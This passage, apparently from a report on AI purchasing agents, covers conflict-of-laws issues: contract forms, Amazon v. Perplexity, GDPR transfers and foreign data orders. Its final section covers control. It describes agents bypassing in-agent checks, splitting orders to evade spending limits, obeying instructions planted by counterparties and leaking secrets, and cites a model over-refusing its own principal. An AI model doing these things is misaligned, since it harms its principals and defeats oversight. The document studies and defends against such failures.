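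Copying Article 20 would stop the loop, but the two engines would still produce different results. Birch's engine would apply Alder's 90-day limit, and Alder's engine would apply Birch's seven-year rule. The outcome would depend on which engine was used, just as a lawsuit can end differently in Germany and in Ohio. EU countries addressed this problem among themselves by having their courts apply the same regulation. Alder and Birch likewise need one precedence rule that both engines apply.

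### When two standard forms disagree

Companies often create a conflict by exchanging standard forms that nobody compares, which lawyers call a *battle of the forms*. Suppose the agents skip the negotiation over payment. Alder's agent sends an order with a form that gives Alder 60 days to pay, and Birch's agent confirms it with a form that gives Alder 30. Birch ships the pumps, and Alder's dock accepts them.

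Germany and the United States both belong to the UN sales convention, which applies to most sales of goods between companies in member countries unless the companies exclude it. Under Article 19 (CISG-online, *Art. 19 CISG*), a reply that accepts an offer but changes it is a rejection and a new offer. Minor changes become part of the contract if the other side doesn't object promptly, but a change to the payment terms isn't minor. Birch's confirmation is therefore a new offer, which Alder accepts by taking the pumps, so Alder has 30 days to pay. This is called the *last-shot rule* because the last form sent before the companies act on the deal sets the terms.

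Until the companies act, they have no contract, even if both agents have marked the order as confirmed. If the price of pumps rises that week, Birch can back out.

The American rule is section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which would apply if the companies excluded the convention and chose Ohio law. A clause that only names Ohio law usually doesn't exclude the convention, because the convention is part of Ohio law too. Under section 2-207, Birch's confirmation can be a valid acceptance even though its terms differ, in which case the companies have a contract immediately.

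The section doesn't clearly settle which payment term that contract contains. Some American courts keep the term in the original offer, which would give Alder 60 days to pay. Most drop both terms and use the code's default, which makes payment due when the buyer receives the goods. The same default applies if Birch's form accepts only on the condition that Alder agrees to Birch's terms, Alder never agrees, and the companies go ahead with the deal anyway.

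The *knock-out rule* drops both terms. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organization that publishes model principles for commercial contracts, adopts it for conflicting standard forms. Some courts and many scholars would also read the UN convention this way, and Germany's highest civil court leaned toward that reading in 2002. The convention also makes payment due roughly on delivery by default.

| Rule | When Alder has to pay |
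|---|---|
| Last shot | 30 days |
| The offer's term stands | 60 days |
| Knock-out | On delivery |

The knock-out rule removes the advantage of sending the last form, but here the default, which neither company would have chosen, leaves Alder worse off than Birch's own form would. Alder could argue that both forms gave it at least 30 days, and a court might agree. If Alder and Birch adopt the knock-out rule for their agents, they should write their own default, such as 45 days.

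The last-shot rule works badly for agents. If each agent answers a conflicting form with its own, they could exchange thousands of forms before the truck leaves, and the payment period would depend on which message arrived last. The Dataspace Protocol avoids this because one side sends the full agreement and the other confirms that text. UNIDROIT's principles also let a company protect itself by making the contract depend on agreement about points that are still open, even minor ones. Alder's agent could attach that condition to the payment period, and whoever decided whether to take delivery would then know the period was unsettled.

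The forms may also name different laws, German law in Alder's and Ohio law in Birch's. Rome I tests a clause under the law that would govern if the clause were valid, and lawyers disagree about how to apply this test when two clauses conflict. If neither clause takes effect, the court applies the law of the seller's home country, which is Ohio law here because Birch is the seller. This kind of default is useful because it doesn't require the companies to have agreed on anything.

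### A user's permission and a platform's ban

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objects to the agent being in its store at all. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued days later. Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive.

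Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily barred the agent from customers' accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", so in her view the user's permission wasn't enough.

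The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on August 4, 2026. It held that the agent is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken the law. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the technical design mattered. Comet runs on the user's own computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court's reasoning might therefore not apply to an agent that logs in from its vendor's servers.

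The ruling depended on who was accessing the site. Once the judges decided it was the user, they didn't have to weigh the user's permission against Amazon's ban. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, which gives Amazon another way to enforce the ban. A customer's permission may therefore protect Perplexity from liability under this hacking law, but the customer may still be breaking a contract with Amazon.

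On September 10, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's request to block Perplexity and left its earlier ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate its Conditions of Use. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the assistant.

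Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That argument is strongest where an agent hides what it is or puts customers' accounts at risk. It's weaker where Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, because a customer may want to skip those parts. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that website operators need the power to exclude others to fend off attacks, but will claim more of it than they should. He also worries that if every site can set its own barriers by contract, people could incur serious legal liability on an ordinary errand.

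### Four precedence rules for agents

Alder and Birch could give their agents four rules based on the legal approaches. Two of the conflicts in the pump order show how differently these rules work.

| Precedence rule | Payment in 30 or 60 days | Deleting the name after 90 days or keeping it for seven years |
|---|---|---|
| The resource owner's rule | No answer, because nobody owns a payment period | Seven years, if the resource is Birch's database |
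| The rule of the side that bears the harm | Unclear, because each side's gain is the other's loss | 90 days |
| The stricter rule | Unclear, because 30 days is stricter on the buyer and 60 on the seller | Unclear, because one rule forbids keeping and the other forbids deleting |
| The rule named in the contract | Whatever the contract names | Whatever the contract names |

**The resource owner's rule** works well for ordinary access. Birch should decide who may read its price list or change its stock records. The rule goes wrong when a system's owner uses it to control something other than access. Owning the database is a poor reason for Birch to decide how long it keeps facts about Alder's employee. Amazon's position raises a similar problem, since a store that can ban agents for security reasons can also ban them for comparing prices.

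**The rule of the side that bears the harm** is close to California's comparative impairment approach. It gives a sensible answer about the name, because a leak would hurt Alder's employee and not Birch. But a company that bears the harm without paying for the precautions will ask for too many of them. Suppose Alder's policy requires suppliers to test each pump for 500 hours. Alder's rule would govern because Alder suffers if a pump fails. If the test costs €60 and the pump sells for €45, Birch would lose money on every pump. This approach also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate the harm they would suffer.

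**The stricter rule** is easy to apply when two limits are on the same scale. If Alder wants a name deleted after 90 days and Cedar, the carrier, deletes names after 30, 30 days satisfies both. Applying the stricter rule can do damage when the rules protect different things. Suppose Birch deletes its login records after 30 days for privacy, while Alder wants suppliers to keep them for 180 days so that they can trace break-ins. If "stricter" means more private, Birch deletes the records on day 30 and no longer has them to trace an intrusion it discovers on day 60. A company could also win every dispute by writing harsher rules than it needs.

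**The rule named in the contract** follows Article 3 of Rome I and is the only one of the four that can settle both questions in the table. Its weakness is that people sign contracts without foreseeing every use of them. Managers thinking of invoices might sign a supply agreement that says the seller's rules govern "order records". An agent would then apply the clause to the name of an employee who never agreed to it. The clause may also reflect only which company had more bargaining power. For this reason, the EU doesn't let a choice of law in a consumer or employment contract take away protection that the consumer's or worker's own law would otherwise guarantee.

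Since each rule fails somewhere, the companies would do better to use them for different matters, in the order that Rome I follows. Their contract would name whose rules govern each subject, such as Birch's for access to Birch's systems and Alder's for details about Alder's staff. For subjects they forgot, it would set a default based on a fact that software can check, such as which company employs the person the data describes. If the default plainly didn't fit a case, the case would go to people at both companies. None of this could override a law that binds either company. Under such a contract, Birch would delete the name on day 91 unless a statute required Birch to keep it.

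### Applying the rules without a judge

The main objection to borrowing from private international law is that it relies on courts. A judge classifies the question, hears both sides, decides whether an exception applies and can order the loser to comply. Two policy engines have no such judge, and each belongs to one of the parties. If Birch's engine classifies the name as accounting data, Birch's rule will govern, and Alder may never find out.

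One reply is that Alder and Birch are companies, and either can sue the other or go to arbitration if the contract provides for it. Most businesses settle questions about their contracts without doing either, because both sides can predict roughly what a court would do. A clear precedence clause therefore gives Birch's managers a reason to delete the name even if Alder never sues. This works only if Alder can identify Birch and prove what Birch agreed to, so it offers little protection against an anonymous agent on the open internet.

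The companies can also choose rules that require less judgment. Software can look up which company employs a person, but it can't reliably determine which company's purposes would suffer more. Interest analysis is therefore more useful to the people who write the contract than to the agents that carry it out. Simple tests will sometimes give the wrong answer, as Rome I's test of the seller's home country does, but for a small order predictability usually matters more than getting every case right.

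Courts are also too slow for many of these disputes. The appeals court ruled on Amazon's temporary order nine months after Amazon's first letter, while an agent may have to act within seconds. The companies could agree on what to do in the meantime, and they should prefer steps they can undo. If they disagree about the name on day 91, Birch can lock it in a file that nobody may use. Birch can quickly delete the name later if Alder turns out to be right, but it couldn't restore a name it had already deleted.

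## When one country's law forbids what another requires

Locking the name in a file gives Alder and Birch time to settle a dispute about their own rules, but they can't settle every dispute themselves. The EU's limits on sending a name to Ohio are mandatory rules, so the companies can't lift them by signing a contract or choosing Ohio law.

The law protects Alder's employee, who hasn't signed the contract and whose rights Alder can't give away. The US government hasn't signed it either, so the companies' promises to each other can't stop an American agency from demanding the name from Birch. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States, largely because of what American agencies could demand.

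### Three legal routes out of the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets two tests for sending personal data abroad. Alder needs a lawful reason to share the name with anyone, such as the order requiring it, and a legal route for sending the name out of the EU.

The easiest route is an *adequacy decision*. SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* (2025) explains that the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses these decisions to approve countries whose data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, even if their laws differ. Companies can then send data to those countries without further permission. The current decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework and publicly promised to follow its privacy rules.

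If Birch hasn't joined, the companies can sign *standard contractual clauses*, which the Commission wrote and companies may add to but not weaken. Birch would promise to protect the name, to tell Alder about any government demand for it if the law allows, and to challenge a demand that looks unlawful. Before signing, the companies must assess whether American law lets Birch keep these promises, and record their reasons. If the law doesn't, Alder must add protection or not send the name. Companies often add encryption, but it would protect less here because Birch has to decrypt a phone number to dial it.

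The assessment depends on the recipient, because the surveillance law that has caused most of the trouble applies to companies that carry or store other people's communications. It probably doesn't cover a pump maker, but it does cover the company that hosts the pump maker's email.

The third route is a set of narrow exceptions. For example, a traveler who books a hotel in Ohio has to give the hotel their name, so the GDPR allows that transfer. The exceptions fit the pump order badly. Alder's employee could consent, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Another exception covers contracts made in the person's interest, but Alder is buying the pumps for itself. Regulators also expect companies to use the contract exceptions only occasionally, and an agent may place hundreds of orders.

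### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The Commission approved the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in 2000. American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles could receive European data. If the principles conflicted with US national security, public interest or law enforcement requirements, the US requirements took precedence.

In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's data transfers to the United States after Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected. The case reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. The court objected that American requirements overrode Safe Harbor's principles without limit. It held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and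 that Europeans had no legal remedy.

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. The US government gave written assurances about surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield too, in July 2020, because American surveillance programs weren't limited to what was strictly necessary. The ombudsperson also wasn't an adequate remedy, because the office wasn't independent of the executive and couldn't give the intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes the failure of both agreements to inadequate privacy protection and redress.

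The 2020 judgment allowed companies to keep using standard clauses but made them responsible for checking the law in the recipient's country. Thousands of companies then had to answer a question that the Commission had twice got wrong, with far less information about American surveillance than the Commission had.

### The Data Privacy Framework

The third attempt changed some of the American rules. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. It also led to a Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and can order intelligence agencies to delete data. A European complains through a national regulator and eventually gets a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies any surveillance. The Commission approved the new framework in July 2023.

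Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the approval. Latombe argued that the review court wasn't independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior permission. The General Court rejected the whole claim on September 3, 2025. It accepted the safeguards for the review court's judges, whom the US attorney general can remove only for cause. For bulk collection, it held that EU law requires at least judicial review afterwards, which the review court provides, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*.

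| Arrangement | In force | What the EU courts found |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | US requirements overrode privacy promises without limit, and Europeans had no legal remedy |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | Surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and the ombudsperson lacked independence and binding powers |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | Protection was adequate when the Commission approved it; an appeal is pending |

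The General Court considered only the facts as they stood in July 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, notes that the Court of Justice has previously looked at the situation at the time of the appeal. Schrems, who now leads the campaign group noyb, calls Latombe's case narrow in the group's *EU-US Data Transfers*. The group also objects that the review court's independence rests on an executive order, not a law. This is a weakness because a president can change such an order without Congress. The General Court answered that the Commission can amend or repeal its approval if American protection weakens.

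Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025, and EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States among the parties. Which date counts has become more important since June 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the EU's approval described FTC members as protected from such removal.

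A month later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the Commission to examine the ruling's effect. The board's chair, Talus (2026), points out in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* that the GDPR makes an independent regulator one of the key elements of adequacy. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* goes further, saying that the framework's whole structure has collapsed. This is wrong as a statement of current law, because the approval stands until the Commission repeals it or a court annuls it.

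Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) that EU and US officials defended the framework on November 19. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. That doesn't answer the objection, which is about the FTC's independence rather than its powers. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission argued more convincingly that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side and doesn't affect other routes such as standard clauses. IAPP's opinion piece *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* likewise argues that the ruling leaves the review court in place.

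The framework therefore remains in force, with more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. Latombe's appeal is undecided, the Commission is still assessing the *Slaughter* ruling, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August. A company can lawfully rely on the framework today, but it should have another route ready because the Court of Justice gave companies no transition period in 2015 or 2020.

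### Fines for transfers

Companies that used the wrong route have paid heavily. These were the largest fines for unlawful transfers through 2025:

| Announced | Company and regulator | Fine | What the regulator found |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Meta, Ireland | €1.2 billion | Meta sent Facebook users' data to the US under standard clauses that didn't make up for US surveillance law |
| May 2025 | TikTok, Ireland | €530 million | Staff in China could open European users' data, and TikTok hadn't shown that it was equally protected there |
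| August 2024 | Uber, Netherlands | €290 million | Uber sent drivers' data to the US for over two years without a valid route |

The TikTok total includes €45 million for failing to inform users properly. All three companies said they would appeal.

Meta's case is the clearest evidence that a contract can't resolve this kind of conflict. Meta had signed the Commission's clauses and added safeguards, but neither could limit what the US government might demand.

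TikTok's case matters more for agents because it shows that data can leave the EU without anyone sending a file. If Cedar stores the dock manager's number in Hamburg and Birch's agent reads it from Ohio, that counts as a transfer. So does Alder's own agent putting the name in a prompt if its language model runs on a server in Virginia, even before Birch has received anything.

*L'arroseur arrosé* (Wery, 2025) describes a January 2025 ruling in which the General Court held the European Commission liable because a "log in with Facebook" option on one of its sites had sent a visitor's data to the United States. The Commission had to pay the visitor €400. The visit took place in 2022, between Privacy Shield and the new framework, when there was no adequacy decision, so the same transfer might have been lawful in 2019 or 2024.

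### The name of Alder's contact

For the pump order, the GDPR is more permissive than Alder's policy. If Birch has joined the Data Privacy Framework, Alder can send the contact's name to Ohio, provided it has a lawful reason. Alder will find it harder to argue that Birch needs a person's name if a role address or a department's number would do.

Under Alder's stricter policy, its agent gets the same answer, "deny", in cases that need different responses:

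| Situation | EU law | Alder's policy | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch has joined the framework and needs the name | Permits | Forbids | Alder's management |
| Birch hasn't joined, but the companies have signed standard clauses after a sound assessment | Permits | Forbids | Alder's management |
| Birch has no valid route | Forbids | Forbids | Nobody at Alder, until Birch has a route |
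| Birch has a route but doesn't need the name | Probably forbids | Forbids | Nobody at Alder, unless the need changes |

To tell these cases apart, the agent needs facts that neither company's rule contains. It can look up Birch in the framework's public list, which also shows the kinds of data Birch's membership covers. Alder's contract records can show whether the companies have signed standard clauses and when someone last reviewed the assessment. Birch has to explain why it wants the name, who else can read it, and from which countries.

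The agent also needs to know where each rule comes from. Alder could add a *source* field to its formal rules. The field would mark the ban on sending names abroad as company policy and identify the manager who may relax it. A separate rule, marked as mandatory, would state the GDPR's requirements.

Birch should add the same field to its seven-year rule. If the source is a tax statute, Birch's agent should give the section number so that a person at Alder can look it up. Without a reference, an agent can easily say "the law requires it" as a bargaining tactic, and a language model that tends to agree may accept the claim. A reference can also narrow the conflict, because a statute that requires Birch to keep invoices for seven years may not require it to keep the phone number of the person who placed the order.

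Alder's agent should not necessarily send the name whenever the law permits it. Alder may have chosen a stricter rule because the law changes so often. A company that never sent names to the United States had nothing to undo in 2015 or 2020. The source field lets a manager decide whether that protection is worth losing a particular order, and it stops the agent from treating a legal ban as negotiable.

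### American orders for data in Europe

So far, Alder could always comply with EU law by not sending the name. A company can't avoid a conflict this way if an American authority orders it to hand over data that EU law forbids it to disclose.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Suppose Alder keeps its purchasing agent's records with an American cloud company, in a data center in Frankfurt. An American prosecutor investigating a supplier for bribery gets a warrant for those records.

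Article 48 of the GDPR points the other way. A foreign court's or authority's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance between governments. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain how a company in the EU should respond:

1. The order alone doesn't justify disclosure. The company needs both a lawful reason under the GDPR and a route for the transfer.
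2. If an international agreement lets foreign authorities contact companies directly, it can supply the lawful reason, and perhaps the route too.
3. If the agreement covers only cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to its own country's authorities.
4. A company that only stores or processes data for a customer must tell the customer and should follow the customer's instructions, unless EU or national law forbids it to tell them.

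Article 48 does not rule out disclosure on other grounds, but the EDPB interprets those grounds narrowly. Consent will usually be inappropriate when an authority is using its official powers. A threat to someone's life could justify disclosure in particular circumstances, but a company's own legitimate interests could do so only exceptionally.

Whether Article 48 applies also depends on who receives the order. It applies if the prosecutor serves the cloud company's German subsidiary. If the prosecutor instead serves the American parent, which then asks the subsidiary for the records, the EDPB says Article 48 doesn't apply, because the order went to a company in the prosecutor's own country. The subsidiary still needs a lawful reason and a route to send the records to its parent. An adequacy decision might provide the route, depending on its scope. An agent that sees only a request from a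 colleague at the parent company may not detect that a warrant prompted it.

The American CLOUD Act lets a cloud provider ask a court to cancel or change an order that would make it break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU and the United States opened talks on an agreement in 2019. Without an agreement, providers have to rely on an older practice, in which American judges weigh the two countries' interests and may still enforce the order. If they do, the provider risks contempt penalties in the United States if it refuses, and an EU fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies.

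### A review procedure for conflicting orders

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation creates the same problem in the opposite direction, but it includes a procedure for dealing with it. It lets an authority in one EU country order a service provider in another to produce data for a criminal case. Under Article 1, which EU Monitor reproduces, it doesn't matter where the data is stored. The rules took effect on August 18, 2026, according to Judge-Raza's *EU e-Evidence* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reports that authorities had begun to issue orders by late September, even though some countries had not yet adopted their national laws. Providers may have only 10 days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency.

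Imagine that a French judge is investigating an online fraud and orders an American email company, through its representative in Ireland, to produce a suspect's messages. American law generally forbids such companies to give the content of messages to foreign governments. Article 17, in the text from the Council of the EU, sets out what happens next:

1. *The provider objects.* It has 10 days from receiving the order to send a reasoned objection to the authority that issued the order and to the enforcing authority, here the Irish one. It has to identify the foreign law and explain why the law applies and how it conflicts with the order. It can't object merely because the data is stored abroad or because the foreign country has no similar procedure.
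2. *The issuing authority reconsiders.* If it still wants the data, it must ask a court in its own country, here France, to review the order. The provider doesn't have to produce anything in the meantime.
3. *The court checks that the conflict is real.* It asks whether the foreign law applies to this case and whether it actually prohibits disclosure. If either answer is no, the court upholds the order.
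4. *The court weighs a real conflict.* It can ask the foreign country's authorities for information, then upholds the order or lifts it.

The regulation lists five factors for the last step and gives particular weight to the first two.

| Factor | The French fraud case |
|---|---|
| The interest that the foreign law protects, such as privacy or national security | Privacy of messages, though the US has less interest in protecting a suspect who lives in France |
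| How closely the criminal case is connected to each country | Suspect, victims and crime are all in France |
| How closely the provider is connected to the foreign country | Closely, since it has its headquarters there |
| The investigating country's interest in the evidence | Depends on how serious and urgent the case is |
| The consequences for the provider, including penalties | It may face legal action in the US |

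The French court would probably uphold the order here. If the suspect were an American living in Ohio and only one small payment had passed through France, the first two factors would weigh against upholding it.

The procedure resembles the approaches that courts use for contracts. Its third step is a check for false conflicts, and its fourth is close to California's comparative impairment test. It is better than leaving the provider to choose, because the provider gets a deadline, a suspension of the order and a decision from a judge. But the judge sits in the country that wants the data, and the decision doesn't bind the other country. If the court upholds the order, the provider must comply or risk a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, and complying may still be illegal in the United States. The regulation protects providers from liability to their users for complying in good faith,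 but only in EU countries.

Such orders will usually go to Alder's and Birch's cloud and email companies rather than to Alder and Birch themselves, because the regulation covers communications, hosting and similar services. A company that runs agents for many customers may hold the messages of both sides to a deal, which would make it an obvious target for an order.

### Certificates and national limits elsewhere

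Governments can agree to recognize certificates for individual companies instead of approving whole countries. They do this under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, whose members include the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea. Certification began in June 2025. An approved body checks a company's privacy practices against a common list of requirements. A Japanese buyer could rely on Birch's certificate instead of examining Birch itself, much as universities rely on a category label.

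The certificate wouldn't help with Alder's order. The EU doesn't accept it as a route for transfers, just as its regulators never approved GÉANT's Code of Conduct. The certificate also has Safe Harbor's main weakness, because it shows how Birch treats data but can't restrain the American government. Member countries keep their own laws, so a company has to follow those as well. The scheme is useful mainly for reducing repeated checks between countries that already trust one another's governments, and it doesn't reconcile contradictory laws.

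Other countries now limit exports of data for reasons besides privacy. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted deals that could give China, Russia and several other countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It covers, for example, precise location data from more than 1,000 American devices. If Cedar tracked that many of its drivers' phones, it could not sell the location data to a Chinese logistics company. It could hire that company to process the data, but only with security measures that the government prescribes. Because the rule protects national security, these restrictions would apply even if the drivers consented or Cedar encrypted or anonymized the data.

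China also restricts data exports, depending on the quantity and sensitivity of the data. Under rules from March 2024, most companies can send ordinary personal data about fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without a special procedure. Above that number, they need a government-approved contract or a certificate, and from one million people they need a government security review. Data that the authorities classify as "important" needs a review regardless of the number. China's equivalent of Article 48 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

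| Rules | What brings a transfer under them | What a contract can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Any personal data, even one name | Provides a route if the recipient's law allows the recipient to comply |
| US: bulk data rule | Sensitive data about many Americans, if a listed country could get access | Can't lift a ban, but can include the security measures that some deals need |
| China: export rules | "Important" data, sensitive personal data or large numbers of people | Provides a route below the level that needs a government review |

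The rules of the EU, the United States and China conflict most sharply when a government wants data from another country, or when a company exports sensitive data in bulk. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the three as developing "fundamentally incompatible" rules for AI, but that description is too strong for ordinary trade in goods. One buyer's name and phone number fall far below the American and Chinese limits, and the GDPR provides a legal way to send them abroad.

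Numerical limits create a separate problem for agents. An agent that handles one order sees only one person's data, so it can't tell when its company is close to a limit. If the company runs 500 such agents, nobody may notice when they have together exported data on more than 100,000 people. The company has to keep a central count and have its policy engine check it before each transfer.

### Stopping, keeping the data in place and asking a person

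An agent that meets a possible conflict of laws should do three things.

Alder's agent should stop the step that involves the data. It shouldn't send the name, but it can offer a role address and continue to negotiate the price and the delivery date.

The agent should leave the data where it is. Moving it to another country, even one that looks safer, may itself be an unlawful export. The agent shouldn't delete anything either. Suppose an Ohio court orders Birch on day 80 to preserve all records of the pump order. If Birch's software deletes the contact file on day 91 as planned, it may destroy evidence. The software should suspend the deletion and lock the file until a person has decided what to do with it.

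The agent should refer the matter to a named person, who at Alder might be the data protection officer. That person needs to see the request, the data's location, the rules that seem to conflict and the deadline. A ten-day deadline leaves time for a lawyer to write an objection, but an eight-hour deadline may pass overnight, so the company needs a substitute who will answer at any hour. The agent shouldn't discuss the request with the counterparty, because some orders forbid the recipient to disclose them. Whoever handles the request should also check that the order is genuine, since criminals have posed as police officers to obtain customers' data.

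A capable language model may know more about data protection law than the purchasing manager who gets the message, and it can help by summarizing the conflict. But it shouldn't make the decision, because the law often has no settled answer. The General Court judged the Data Privacy Framework by the facts of 2023, while the Court of Justice may consider later facts. Article 17 also leaves it to a judge to weigh the interests. Whoever decides for Alder chooses which legal risk the company takes, and Alder's managers will have to answer to a regulator for that choice.

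Referring every transfer to a person would soon cause the approval fatigue that NIST warned about. Alder's lawyers can avoid this by deciding common cases once and giving each decision an expiry date. For example, they might allow agents to send business contact details to suppliers that have joined the Data Privacy Framework, until the end of the year. The policy engine would look up the decision before every transfer and refer only new cases to a person. If the Court of Justice annuls the framework, the lawyers can withdraw that one decision, and every agent at Alder will stop relying on it the same day.

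## Holding agents to the agreed rules

Withdrawing a decision stops Alder's agents only if they can't act without checking it first. Alder could put its rules in the agents' instructions and rely on the model to follow them, or have a policy engine check each action before it takes effect. The engine gives firmer control, but it can only check actions that pass through it, against rules that somebody has written for it.

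### Instructions and outside checks

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) compares ways of enforcing rules by how they affect the paths an agent might take through a task. An instruction such as "never send staff names abroad" makes forbidden paths less likely but can't stop the agent from taking one. Removing the agent's access to email closes every path that uses email, including harmless ones. A policy engine can decide case by case whether to allow an action, but it should run outside the agent, because an agent that can write and run code might bypass a check inside its own program.

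Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, compared instructions with a check in software. In Liu's test, an agent negotiates refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person, who sets a limit, has facts to keep private and wants to approve certain steps first. These are the results for one small model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Took an unauthorized step | Disclosed a secret | Obeyed instructions planted by the other side | Reached a deal |
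|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 12% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| Basic instructions and a checklist of duties | 8% | 49% | 20% | 55% |
| Basic instructions and Li and Shi's loyalty rules | 3% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Basic instructions and a software check on binding steps | 2% | 57% | 35% | 54% |

The software check prevented most unauthorized steps, and the agent closed only slightly fewer deals. It didn't reduce disclosures, because it didn't read the agent's messages. Li and Shi's rules reduced both problems, but the agent then closed fewer than half as many deals. The figures for planted instructions are the least certain, since the rate with basic instructions alone varied between 46% and 57% when Liu repeated the test.

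The effect of instructions also depends on the model. In a single run of Li and Shi's test, their rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. GPT-5-mini already tended to refuse its own principal's requests, and warnings about a hostile stranger made it refuse them more often.

Alder should therefore use both methods. With good instructions, the agent seldom proposes something forbidden, and the engine stops it when it does. The engine has to check messages as well as purchases.

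### Checks on both sides of a message

When Alder's agent accepts an offer from Birch, the checks could run in this order:

1. Alder's agent drafts the acceptance.
2. Alder's engine compares the price with the current limit and searches the text for staff names and other restricted information. If the draft fails, nothing leaves Alder.
3. Birch's engine checks the message on arrival against Birch's own rules. Under ADR 0008, Microsoft's proposal for calls between organizations, it also applies any limits that Alder's agent has declared.
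4. Birch's agent replies, and Alder's software looks for planted instructions in the reply before the model reads it.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) explains that the outgoing check matters so much for a purchasing agent because the company can't withhold sensitive information from it. The agent needs to know the company's stock levels and price limits to negotiate well. The check can consider who will receive a message and whether the message commits the company to anything. For example, it might let the agent tell a long-term partner, but not a new supplier, that stock is running low.

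Alder controls only the checks on its own side, and they work only if the agent has no other way to reach Birch. The gateway, not the agent, should therefore hold the credentials for Birch's system. If Alder rents its agent from a vendor that supplies only activity logs, it can detect violations afterwards but can't prevent them. Alder also has to decide what happens when the engine fails. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping the agents wherever regulation demands control, and following that advice means budgeting for a reliable engine.

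### Sequences that break a rule

Alder's agent may spend up to €20,000 without approval. It could buy 800 pumps for €36,000 by placing two orders of €18,000 each, and an engine that checked each order separately would allow both.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of the agent, the steps it has taken so far, its proposed next step, and a record shared by all of the organization's agents. The function returns the probability that the next step breaks the rule. A rule against split orders would add the agent's earlier purchases to the new one, and the shared record would make it possible to detect an order split between two agents. The engine can keep a few running values, such as the amount spent and whether a person has approved, instead of rereading the whole history each time.

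Most rules give a plain yes or no. For the rest, the engine combines the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on into the chance that the step breaks at least one rule:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

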